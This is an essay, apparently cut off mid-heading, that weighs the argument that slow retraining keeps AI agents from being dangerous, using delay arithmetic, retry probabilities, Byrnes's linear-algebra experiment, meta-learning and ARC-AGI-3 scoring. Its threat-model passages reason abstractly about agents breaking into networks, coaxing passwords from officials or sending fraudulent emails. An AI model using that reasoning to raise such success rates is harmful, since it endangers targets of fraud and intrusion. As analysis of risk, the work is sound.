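# Retraining between versions and learning within a task: which dangerous uses of AI need which

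## The argument that retraining comes too late

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in an artificial neural network influences another. Together, the weights determine the network's output for a given input, whether that output is text or a command to a computer. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, until the output becomes useful.

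Developers train models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from the internet, books and other collections, which teaches it language and a great deal of general knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions and completes tasks, for instance by using human ratings or practice problems whose answers a program can check. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, gives this two-stage account of its Claude Sonnet 5.5. It adds that the training data may include users' feedback, bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted it to train on. The company then tests and releases the model, and the weights stay fixed from the day of release.

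*Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on its weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a returning user, its software has saved notes in a separate database and added them to the model's input. There are decent reasons for not updating the weights during use. New training tends to overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated itself on every remark from the public would also soon learn whatever its worst users wanted to teach it, and it would drift away from the version that the company had tested for safety.

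Developers improve a model by replacing it with a new version. Retraining here means changing the weights between versions, partly with data from deployed copies, so that every later copy benefits. Developers can continue training from the existing weights rather than start from random ones, and can mix in older training data to limit how much the model forgets.

A task is one continuous attempt at a goal, from the first instruction to success or failure (the technical literature says "episode"). During a task the model works from its weights and its context, which is the text and other data it can read while it works, including its own notes. Contexts have become large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens for that model, or roughly 555,000 words. The model's behaviour can change during a task because its context changes, for example when an error message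 arrives or a person answers an email. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens with the weights fixed. The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it tools, stores its notes and selects what stays in the context when space runs out.

Adaptation latency is the time between the first evidence of a new condition and behaviour that suits it. Suppose a company moves the login page of its internal website. An agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering) might read the error, look for the new page and carry on, with a latency of seconds. If it cannot work out what has happened, it may have to wait for a new version trained on data that includes the change. This wait, called the retraining delay, lasts until the next data cutoff (the date after which no new material enters the training set) and then through training, testing and release. The whole process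 usually takes weeks or months.

### Four premises and a conclusion

One kind of scepticism about AI danger starts from the distance between those two speeds. The sceptic can grant that companies improve their models, even that they improve them fast. But an agent that is trying to get into a guarded network, or to talk a wary official into handing over a password, is in the middle of a task, and next quarter's model is of no use to it there. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

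1. Dangerous acts meet conditions that were absent from training.
2. Those conditions appear or change during the task.
3. Retraining is slower than the task.
4. A model with fixed weights learns little within a task.

Therefore retraining on deployment data does not make such an agent dangerous.

For a single agent making a single attempt, the conclusion follows from the premises, but some premises are more secure than others. Retraining is almost certainly slower than a task that takes hours or days. Absence from training is a matter of degree. No training set contains the exact network that an intruder will face, but it may contain thousands of similar ones, and a model that has practised on those may need little or no adaptation. The conclusion depends most on the claim that a model learns little within a task, which only experiments can settle.

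The conclusion also covers only one route to danger, through retraining on lessons from deployed copies. A model could be dangerous on the day of its release without any such lessons. The argument doesn't consider that an agent might succeed after many attempts, or that a user might notice it is stuck and give it a hint.

### Who argues which part

The pieces of the argument come mostly from people who were writing about something else. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) did much to popularise the complaint that models do not improve on the job. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that can do most of the mental work people do.) By June 2025 he had spent, by his estimate, more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show. He rated the models five out of ten at this,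 but his main objection was that they did not get better. A human editor notices small things and improves over months, whereas with a model he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who must then play the piece without having practised it.

That supports a claim about what happens between tasks, but Patel's account of what happens within one is nearly the opposite of what the sceptic needs. When he wrote an essay with a model paragraph by paragraph, its first suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he had rewritten a few. It bothered him that the model lost this understanding when the session ended. He also doubted that written summaries could preserve it, since a coding agent he used would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary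 had left out the reason for it. These losses are a serious defect in an employee, but much less of one in a burglar, who only needs the understanding to last until the job is done.

Patel returned to the argument six months later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then, developers were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments where models practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel took this as a sign that developers did not expect models to learn such skills on the job. He described a dinner with a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answered that nobody will build one training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small job. His best support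 for the premise about conditions absent from training is that much useful work depends on local details like these.

Both essays are about how useful the models are and when general intelligence will come, not about danger. In June 2025 Patel put even odds on AI learning on the job as humans do by 2032, and in the same essay he said it was sensible to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028. Sceptics about danger who cite him are using his observations but leaving out his opinion.

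*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also describes how a slow loop might work well. Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with suggesting that many agents could go out, do jobs, and bring what they learned back to a central model that absorbs it in batches. Patel expected diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each bring back a lot, but the millionth might bring back nothing that the others had missed. A reader who replied to the essay argued that tens of thousands of copies gathering data could learn new jobs faster than humans do, even if each lesson took a thousand times more data. The reader made an exception for the skill of winning a war, because the copies would need to practise it and nobody can send a thousand of them into a thousand different wars.

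Yarrow Bouchard (2025) comes closest to the full set of premises in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, that current systems learn very slowly, and that a larger stock of fixed skills is no substitute. The main example is AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard calculates that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster, even if a human professional has played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, a total of about 23 years.

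Bouchard reports a conjecture among top players that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the league is small, so the same people played the program repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. He says the program has the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but that a human would have it in a best-of-a-hundred match played over a month. This closely matches the sceptic's picture, in which new conditions arise during the contest and the player cannot change in time. The evidence is thin, however. Bouchard calls the explanation anecdotal, and AlphaStar was built for one game and could not read an account of its last hundred defeats. The factor of 2,500 measures how slowly training changes weights, so it doesn't show how much a language model can learn from its context.

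Bouchard's essay is also about general intelligence. It puts the chance of achieving it before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand and does not discuss attacks or misuse. One of its supporting claims, that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, has not held up well. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed two open problems in black hole physics among those its new models had solved. This shows that models with fixed weights can go well beyond their training examples, though not that they can adapt quickly to a changing opponent. It therefore weakens the inference that a model can't do something because it was absent from training.

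*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short online note, calls monthly retraining "only a bandaid". It describes a developer that collects records of successful work by its coding agents, includes them in the next model's training, and releases a new model every month. The note accepts that this could produce a very strong coding agent, but argues that it would not automate whole jobs, because it improves only the model's world model, meaning its general expectations about how things go. Retraining does not update the world state, the running record of where the current job stands, which exists only in the network's stored working data for the text in its context.

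The distinction is a good one, because retraining may teach an agent what corporate networks are usually like but not which machine in this particular network went offline ten minutes ago. Still, the note places the world state in the context, where a model can use it for as long as the task fits. The problems it raises are limited space and the need to compress experience over an unlimited time. Again, it discusses the automation of jobs and does not mention danger.

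Bouchard and Patel give less support than one might expect to the premise that a model learns little within a task. Bouchard asserts it on the grounds that training is slow, and Patel's own experience counts against it. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, has argued more directly that fixed weights limit what a model can learn in use. Some commentators doubt that the issue matters much. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that models could still transform the world without continual learning, even if they stayed at roughly their current level.

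### How long retraining takes, and when that is too long

A little arithmetic helps to separate the claims. The figures that follow are an illustration, chosen for round numbers.

Suppose a developer sets a data cutoff every six weeks and then needs four weeks to train and test a new version. A new obstacle, say an unfamiliar kind of security check, turns up at some random moment between two cutoffs. On average it waits three weeks for the next cutoff and four more for the release. The mean retraining delay T is therefore

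T = 3 + 4 = 7 weeks.

An obstacle that turns up just before a cutoff gets its answer in four weeks, and one that just misses it waits ten.

Retraining helps with a task in progress only if T is shorter than the time left and someone swaps in the new version mid-task. An agent with two days left gains nothing from retraining. The sceptic is right about this, and no plausible speeding-up of the release schedule would change it.

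Later tasks are another matter. Let D be the useful life of what was learned, meaning how long it stays true before the obstacle changes or disappears. If agents run into the obstacle at an even rate throughout its life, those who meet it in the first T weeks get no benefit from retraining, and those who meet it afterwards do. The share of encounters that benefits is

max(0, 1 − T/D).

With D = 52 weeks, the share is 1 − 7/52, or 87%. With D = 5 weeks, it is zero, because the obstacle has gone before the new model arrives. That zero assumes the average delay. Averaged over all possible dates, the share is a little under 2%, because a few short-lived obstacles will appear just before a cutoff. The same developer with the same schedule can therefore be too late for one obstacle and early enough for another. The layout of a popular accounting program may stay the same for years, while a guard's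 rota may change next week and the mood of someone on the telephone can change within a minute.

The formula favors retraining in some respects, because it assumes that one encounter is enough to teach the lesson and that the record of it reaches the developer. Often the record will not reach the developer. According to VKTR, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for thirty days but has said it will not use that data for training, a policy it announced for business customers. People who use agents for crime also have reasons not to share their records. But a developer can build practice versions of an obstacle it has only heard about, without waiting for a deployed copy to run into it.

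### The schedule in autumn 2026

Real releases come at intervals close to the one in the illustration. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days (about ten weeks) later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days (about eleven weeks) later, according to the count in 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*.

The gap between releases is only part of the delay, and the published data cutoffs suggest a much longer one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a training cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June. Anthropic lists a June cutoff for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, gives 18 May.

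| Model | Data or knowledge cutoff | Release (2026) | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June | about 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September | about 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November | about 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September | 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November | 26 |

Where a source gives only the month, the count starts from the end of that month, so the true delay may be up to four weeks longer. Four weeks from cutoff to release now looks optimistic. Something that first happened between the cutoffs of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came on average about eleven weeks before the later cutoff, and the release followed nine weeks after that cutoff, so T was about 20 weeks. For the two OpenAI models, T was about 27 weeks. If an obstacle lasts a year, retraining would then help in 62% of encounters with the Fable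 delay and 47% with the OpenAI delay, compared with 87% in the illustration.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a cutoff of this kind mainly describes a model's general knowledge. Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 at coding although both list the same cutoff month, so the improvement did not come from newer general text. Developers can add practice problems and work records in post-training, and the published cutoffs do not show how recent that material is. If a developer releases every ten weeks and can add such material until four weeks before release, T is 5 + 4 = 9 weeks and the share for a year-long obstacle is 83%. For most lessons, T is presumably between 9 and 27 weeks.

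Counting releases can also overstate how often new experience from the field reaches a model's weights. 杨 (2026) reported in *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* that Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. But the fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, was a reworking of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AI「Gemini 4 Neon」発表 Carbonを基に作り替え、API料金は入力3ドル* (2026), and need not have added any such experience.

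Even with these corrections, retraining comes too late for the task in progress, since 9 weeks and 27 weeks are both too long for an agent with two days left. The corrections matter for obstacles that last a few months. For an obstacle that lasts 26 weeks (D = 26), the benefit is 65% at a delay of 9 weeks, 23% at 20 weeks and nothing at 27.

### Trying again without learning anything

There is a way to succeed at hard things that involves no adaptation at all, which is to try many times. If each of N independent tries has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

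1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try has a 2% chance of success (p = 2%), there is a 64% chance that at least one of fifty tries succeeds, even though no copy has learned anything from any other. This is a normal way to work for someone who sends fraudulent emails, and the sceptic's four premises could all be true of every email.

Retraining makes repetition more effective. If a new version raises the chance of success per try from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries rises from 64% to 87%. An improvement that is hard to notice in a single task can therefore matter a good deal across many. This is one way retraining on deployment data could make a population of agents more dangerous without helping any agent mid-task.

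The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model. They share the same weights, so they are likely to share the same blind spots. Suppose that 2% of targets have a weakness the model always finds, and the other 98% have a defence it never gets past. The average success rate is 2%, as before, but the chance that at least one of fifty tries at a randomly chosen target succeeds is also only 2%, because a defence that stops the first try stops the others too.

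Mixed cases fall in between. If half of all targets are closed to the model and each try at the other half has a 4% chance of success, the average is again 2%. Fifty tries at one target then succeed about 44% of the time, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. When one shared obstacle blocks every try, success requires changing the weights, the content of the context, or the target. Spreading the tries over fifty different targets restores much of the independence. A fraudster can do this, but it doesn't help someone who wants to get into one particular building.

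### Four questions to ask of any case

Whether the argument holds for an activity depends on a few facts about that activity, most of which have little to do with AI.

1. Does the obstacle outlast the retraining delay? If it does, the slow loop can deal with it, and what looks like adaptation may be something the model already had in its weights when it started. If it lasts days or minutes, only learning within the task will do, unless the agent can succeed without adapting.

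2. Does an opponent respond? A responsive opponent is a person or system that changes its behaviour because of what the agent does. Against one, the useful life of a lesson depends on how often the agent uses it: a trick that works on Monday may cause the defender to close the gap on Tuesday. A mountain or a chemical reaction does not do this.

3. Can failures be absorbed? Repetition needs failures to be cheap, and they must not warn the target. Fifty ignored emails cost almost nothing. A failed break-in may set off an alarm that makes the next forty-nine harder, and in some activities the first failure ends the attempt for good.

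4. Does a human supply the adaptation? An operator who reads the agent's log and tells it to try another door can bring the latency down to minutes with the weights fixed throughout. To someone worried about criminals who use AI, it makes little difference where the idea came from. Someone worried about an AI system acting on its own should not count such a success as evidence that the system can adapt.

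## Learning a new subject with fixed weights

Much of what an agent learns during a task is small, such as a password, the layout of a website, or the fact that a server is down. A language model can use such facts once they are in its context. The AI safety writer Steven Byrnes accepts this, but he doubts that the same is true of subjects in which a learner has to form new concepts and then build further ones on top of them.

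### The linear algebra experiment

In March 2026 Byrnes described an experiment that, as far as he knew, nobody had run. Researchers would strip the usual training data of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and of grids of numbers called matrices, and of everything that depends on it. They would train a language model on the rest, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly, or to take the subject further. Byrnes strongly expects the model to fail.

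His reasons come from the way a model produces text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the context through a fixed stack of layers, often between a few dozen and a little over a hundred, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another within a pass.

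Suppose the model reaches a sentence about eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. Interpreting the sentence requires the concept of matrix multiplication, which in turn requires the concept of a matrix. An ordinary model has these concepts in its weights, but the model in the experiment must work them out from the textbook, in the right order, within the single pass that produces its first token. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers for that. The model still produces a token, then starts the next pass with the same weights, which still contain no linear algebra.

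Byrnes does not think notes would help either. A note about eigenvectors is just more text to the model, and if it could not understand the textbook, it will not understand the note. A student with the same books and a notepad would also be lost at first, but she would understand the subject after some weeks because reading changes her brain. Byrnes adds that her finished notes would help her little if she could send them back to herself on the first day.

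He also offers some indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and models do worst in private codebases full of odd, interlocking details that nobody has described online. Both observations fit his theory but have other explanations. For example, pretraining also supplies ordinary facts. His case therefore depends mainly on the argument about layers.

### Notes, stored activations and practice

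The main reply in the discussion that followed was that the limit on serial steps applies to one pass, while a model that reasons in writing makes thousands of them. Each token comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so with L layers and T tokens of written reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps is about L × T. For example, a model with a hundred layers that writes ten thousand tokens can have a chain of about a million steps.

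As another commenter noticed, whatever goes from the top layer of one forward pass in that chain to the bottom layer of the next must fit into a single token. If the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

Besides the tokens themselves, a later pass can also use activations, the intermediate results that the model stores for every token so far. One participant argued that, in its effect on the next token, changing these stored results is not very different from changing the weights. If the model writes a clear explanation of a matrix, the activations stored at the end of that explanation might hold a usable version of the concept. However, a layer can only use results from lower layers. The most processed results are in the upper layers, so a new pass can only use them late in its own processing.

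The same participant thought reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could deal with this. It could reward models for writing explanations suited to their own lower layers, trying several versions of an explanation, and detecting when one has not worked. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

Byrnes was not persuaded, because he treats the textbook and the notes together as one longer textbook. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that was never trained on linear algebra, and he would still doubt that the model could understand them if it reasoned in writing over ten thousand passes.

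His answer seems to assume that a pass either understands eigenvectors or produces nothing of use. But a pass could produce a slightly helpful note about multiplying two small matrices, and that note could make the next one slightly better. No single pass would then have to understand the whole subject. The replies show that he has not proved the task impossible, but they do not show that any model can do it. The remaining questions are empirical: whether such notes exist for a given model, whether training finds them, and whether larger models need less help from them.

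### What Byrnes does not conclude

Byrnes does not want readers to conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot possibly scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to invent a system that really does keep learning, though by changing its weights. He also limits his claim to long periods. He thinks a large group of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for a hundred years would come out with new sciences, and that language models would not. He sees no such gap over one minute, because people can't form many new concepts in that time either. He cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updating.

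Another of Byrnes's answers is a problem for sceptics about danger. A commenter pointed out that models could already do programming work that takes a skilled person eight hours, and that finding one's way around a new codebase surely involves some learning. Byrnes replied that it would not for someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he estimated would take about a century of reading day and night. Such a person, he said, could do the job by combining familiar things in new ways.

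If that is right, a model can do a full day of skilled work on an unfamiliar system without learning anything in his sense. The sceptic's fourth premise, that a fixed-weight model learns little within a task, could then be true and still offer no protection, because few crimes require anything like creating a new branch of mathematics.

### Slow training that teaches fast learning

A more general reply to the premise, much older than language models, is that training is slow but can teach a system to learn quickly. Researchers call this meta-learning. An outer loop adjusts the weights over many practice problems, and an inner loop improves behaviour within one problem while the weights stay the same.

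A toy case shows how this works. A player has two buttons and ten presses. One button pays a coin 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and chance decides before each game which is which. Knowing the right button from the last game is worthless, so a player who ignores the results wins five coins on average. Now take the rule "press again if it paid, otherwise switch". The first press wins 0.5 coins on average. From then on the player is on the good button 90% of the time, so each press wins

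0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 coins,

and the whole game brings in 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88. If the outer loop rewards total winnings over thousands of games, it will favour weights that carry out this rule or a better one. Those weights contain no information about which button is good today, but they find out within a press or two.

In general, the outer loop looks for weights θ that maximise

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

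where r₁ to r_H are the rewards in one problem of H steps and the average E runs over the whole family of practice problems. Each action may depend on everything that the network has seen so far in that problem. This dependence makes learning with fixed weights possible, and scoring the whole run makes it pay to explore early.

RL² (2016), from researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI, was an early demonstration. It trained a recurrent network, which carries a working memory from step to step, and kept that memory across several attempts at the same problem. On small gambling problems, the network did about as well as hand-designed strategies. In mazes, it tended to reach the goal faster on the second attempt than on the first. DeepMind's AdA (2023) applied the idea on a much larger scale, in a simulated three-dimensional world with an enormous variety of games, some with hidden rules about what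 happens when two objects touch. In games it had not trained on, AdA experimented, worked out such rules and improved over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

AdA is strong evidence against the claim that fixed weights prevent fast learning. But its test games came from the same generator as its practice games, so it mostly had to work out which rules of a familiar kind applied. Byrnes makes this objection to research in which a network imitates records of another program learning. He thinks these networks have learned what the teacher learned, not how to learn. As a test, he proposes ending the records well before the teacher reaches its best score and seeing whether the student keeps improving beyond anything it was shown. One participant thought he had found a paper with such a result, but withdrew the claim after looking at the graph again. Another trained a small network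 on 50-step records of a standard gambling strategy and found that it still worked at step 100, although that strategy needs little more than a running tally for each option.

Byrnes goes further and argues that no outer loop, whether it uses imitation or rewards, can teach fixed weights to reproduce millions of steps of real learning. He says the only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it. That may well be true of a century of science, but a task that lasts a week doesn't obviously need that kind of learning.

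### The laboratories' bet

AI companies are now spending heavily on a version of this, which Patel describes in his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Developers train models on millions of problems with checkable answers, in thousands of practice environments, and hope the models develop a general skill of getting their bearings in an unfamiliar problem, trying things, and recovering from mistakes. Patel estimates that models need about a million times more data during training than people do. Optimists answer that a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so what matters is how fast the model learns within a session. A new employee may take six months to become useful, and if six months of work fits in the context, the weights may never need to change on the job.

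Some people at Anthropic have sounded confident about continual learning in general. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying there is some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". It also reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

Patel thinks the approach works but doubts that it is enough. His most original point is that some tasks are much harder to replay than others. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and have them all try to add a missing feature, but it can't send a thousand agents through the checkout of a real online shop, because the shop will notice and block them. He suspects this is one reason why models had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at writing code, though the results of both are easy to check. Copies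 of popular websites would solve that problem, but nobody can copy an election, a court case or the first five years of a company, and the result in such cases may take years and happen only once.

Patel also wonders whether practice on short problems carries over to long ones. Amodei had told him that a model trained with short contexts may do worse with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that the skill does not transfer well, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark. This is fairly weak evidence, since a developer can also train on longer contexts.

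The rest of his doubts concern what happens after the session. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, he calculates that each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits of weights per token of training text. He therefore expects that models will have to compress lessons into their weights. One method trains the plain model to make the same predictions as a copy that still has the whole session in its context. A more speculative method has the model build a simulation of its job and practise there. He suggests that by the end of 2027 agents might work for a week at a time and pass on what they learned to later sessions. For an agent with one task to finish this week, only his doubts about replay and length matter.

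### Models that stop in 1930

Nobody seems to have run Byrnes's experiment as he described it, but there have been similar ones. For *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text included no programming manuals, since digital computers did not yet exist. The researchers showed the model some short functions in the programming language Python and asked it to write others, with a hundred tries at each problem.

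The model solved a few problems, each with either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of what an inverse is. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with size.

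This result seems to favour Byrnes, but the test was hard for reasons that have little to do with his argument. The model was given examples but no textbook, it was small by current standards, and much of its training text came from poor machine transcriptions of old print. In a controlled comparison, training on such text achieved only 30% of what the same computing power achieved on human transcriptions, or about 70% after some simple cleaning. The steady improvement with model size is perhaps the most informative result, because there would be no particular reason to expect it if models were strictly limited in forming concepts from context.

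Results in physics have been no better. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It did not pursue the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books.

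Success in such experiments would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets in through misdated documents and modern footnotes. Talkie, for example, had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this problem by testing how surprising each of 2,344 historical events is to a model and whether the model can recall those after its cutoff. Using an invented subject avoids the problem. Zhang (2026) does this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which tests separately whether a model can infer the laws of an unfamiliar physics, formulate them, predict from them and review its own work.

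Modern models have a training cutoff too, and *InquiTree* (2026) compares how well research agents do on scientific papers from before and after that date. The agents did worse on the later papers, and the study concludes that they rely heavily on what they already know. It used a pool of 30 papers and estimated some of the cutoffs, and the later papers may also be harder. Still, the result is a warning that agents can score well on old problems partly from memory.

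### New results from old concepts

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how much a model can discover beyond its training data. The theory starts from facts that occur exactly once in that data. If there are many of them, the data probably misses many other true facts, and a well-calibrated model will give some probability to statements it has never seen, some of which will be discoveries and some errors.

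Let μ be the number of one-off facts divided by the number of training documents. Suppose that each plausible unseen statement has a chance between α and β of being true, and that the model wastes a share ρ of its guesses about unseen things on implausible ones. Leaving out some error terms, the expected probability that the model produces a discovery lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ.

With μ = 20%, α = 25%, β = 50% and ρ = 50%, that is between 2.5% and 10%. If a quarter of the plausible guesses are true, the model makes three mistakes for every discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training two families of open models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They scored the models on answers from after the models' cutoffs. Training on more one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries.

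So a model with fixed weights can find things that it never saw, and its training data affects how many. But a new chemical formula can be written in terms the model already knows. In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind grants that a language model might derive the consequences of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it is structurally incapable of coming up with those assumptions. An experiment from July suggests a similar limit. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model came up with a different incorrect law for each system.

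Mathematics in 2026 has been harder to fit into this picture. In March, Byrnes said that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had produced no useful new conceptual frames. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan, who is not an AI enthusiast, called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that it had combined ideas already in the literature and had not made a leap like Einstein's. AI models also contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a construction in which the equations of fluid flow break down in finite time.

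On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof by working with Claude. It is written in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines long and has passed several independent checks, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). There is no version that a person can read, and Alpöge's attempt to produce one came to more than 250,000 pages.

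For that reason nobody can yet tell whether the proof contains a deep new concept or a very large number of small steps that use known concepts. Either way, it is evidence against a strong form of the claim about notes, because a proof this long must contain a great many intermediate results that were in no training set, and later parts have to use earlier ones. It is weaker evidence about learning a subject from nothing, since number theory was in the training data and Alpöge may have supplied some of the direction himself.

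Lean also rejects mistakes immediately using only computing time, which few other settings can match. This means a model that is wrong three times out of four can still make progress. Byrnes had made this point in the spring about an earlier mathematical system, noting that people did mathematics for centuries without such a checker. A mathematician also knows all the rules from the start, while an agent in an unfamiliar environment may have to discover them by acting, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 require.

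## Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to track the gap between human and machine learning, launched it in March 2026. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by playing, so the games are a fairly direct test of the premise that a model with fixed weights learns little within a task.

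### The games and the human testers

At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and picks one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so the model has no time limit. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the prompt at launch was five sentences long. Apart from instructions on how to reply, it stated only that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win.

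The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things on the screen pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine rules that the player has already met. Random key-pressing almost never gets past the first level. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

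The foundation has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, and the median attempt took a little over seven minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The slogan that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that each game met this threshold. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the fourteen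 who tried another did.

### How the score works

The score measures how many actions the model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model earns

(h/a)².

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a finished level scores at least about 4%.

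A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which makes up for a weaker level elsewhere. (The formula in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that plays the first three levels of five at human speed and then gets stuck earns

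(1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%.

The final score is the average over all games, so a score of 30% could come from a model that finishes every game slowly or from one that plays well and then gets stuck.

The human baseline has changed once. At launch it was the second-best tester on each level, so one lucky run could set the standard. In April the foundation switched to the median tester and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. These changes added about half a percentage point to scores, which is a lot for a model scoring 0.5% but makes no real difference to the later results. The technical report calls the new baseline the "upper median", because when four people finish a level it uses the third-best. Every version of the baseline includes only people who completed the level, so on a hard level the "median human" is a better player than the typical tester.

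### From under 1% to 100%

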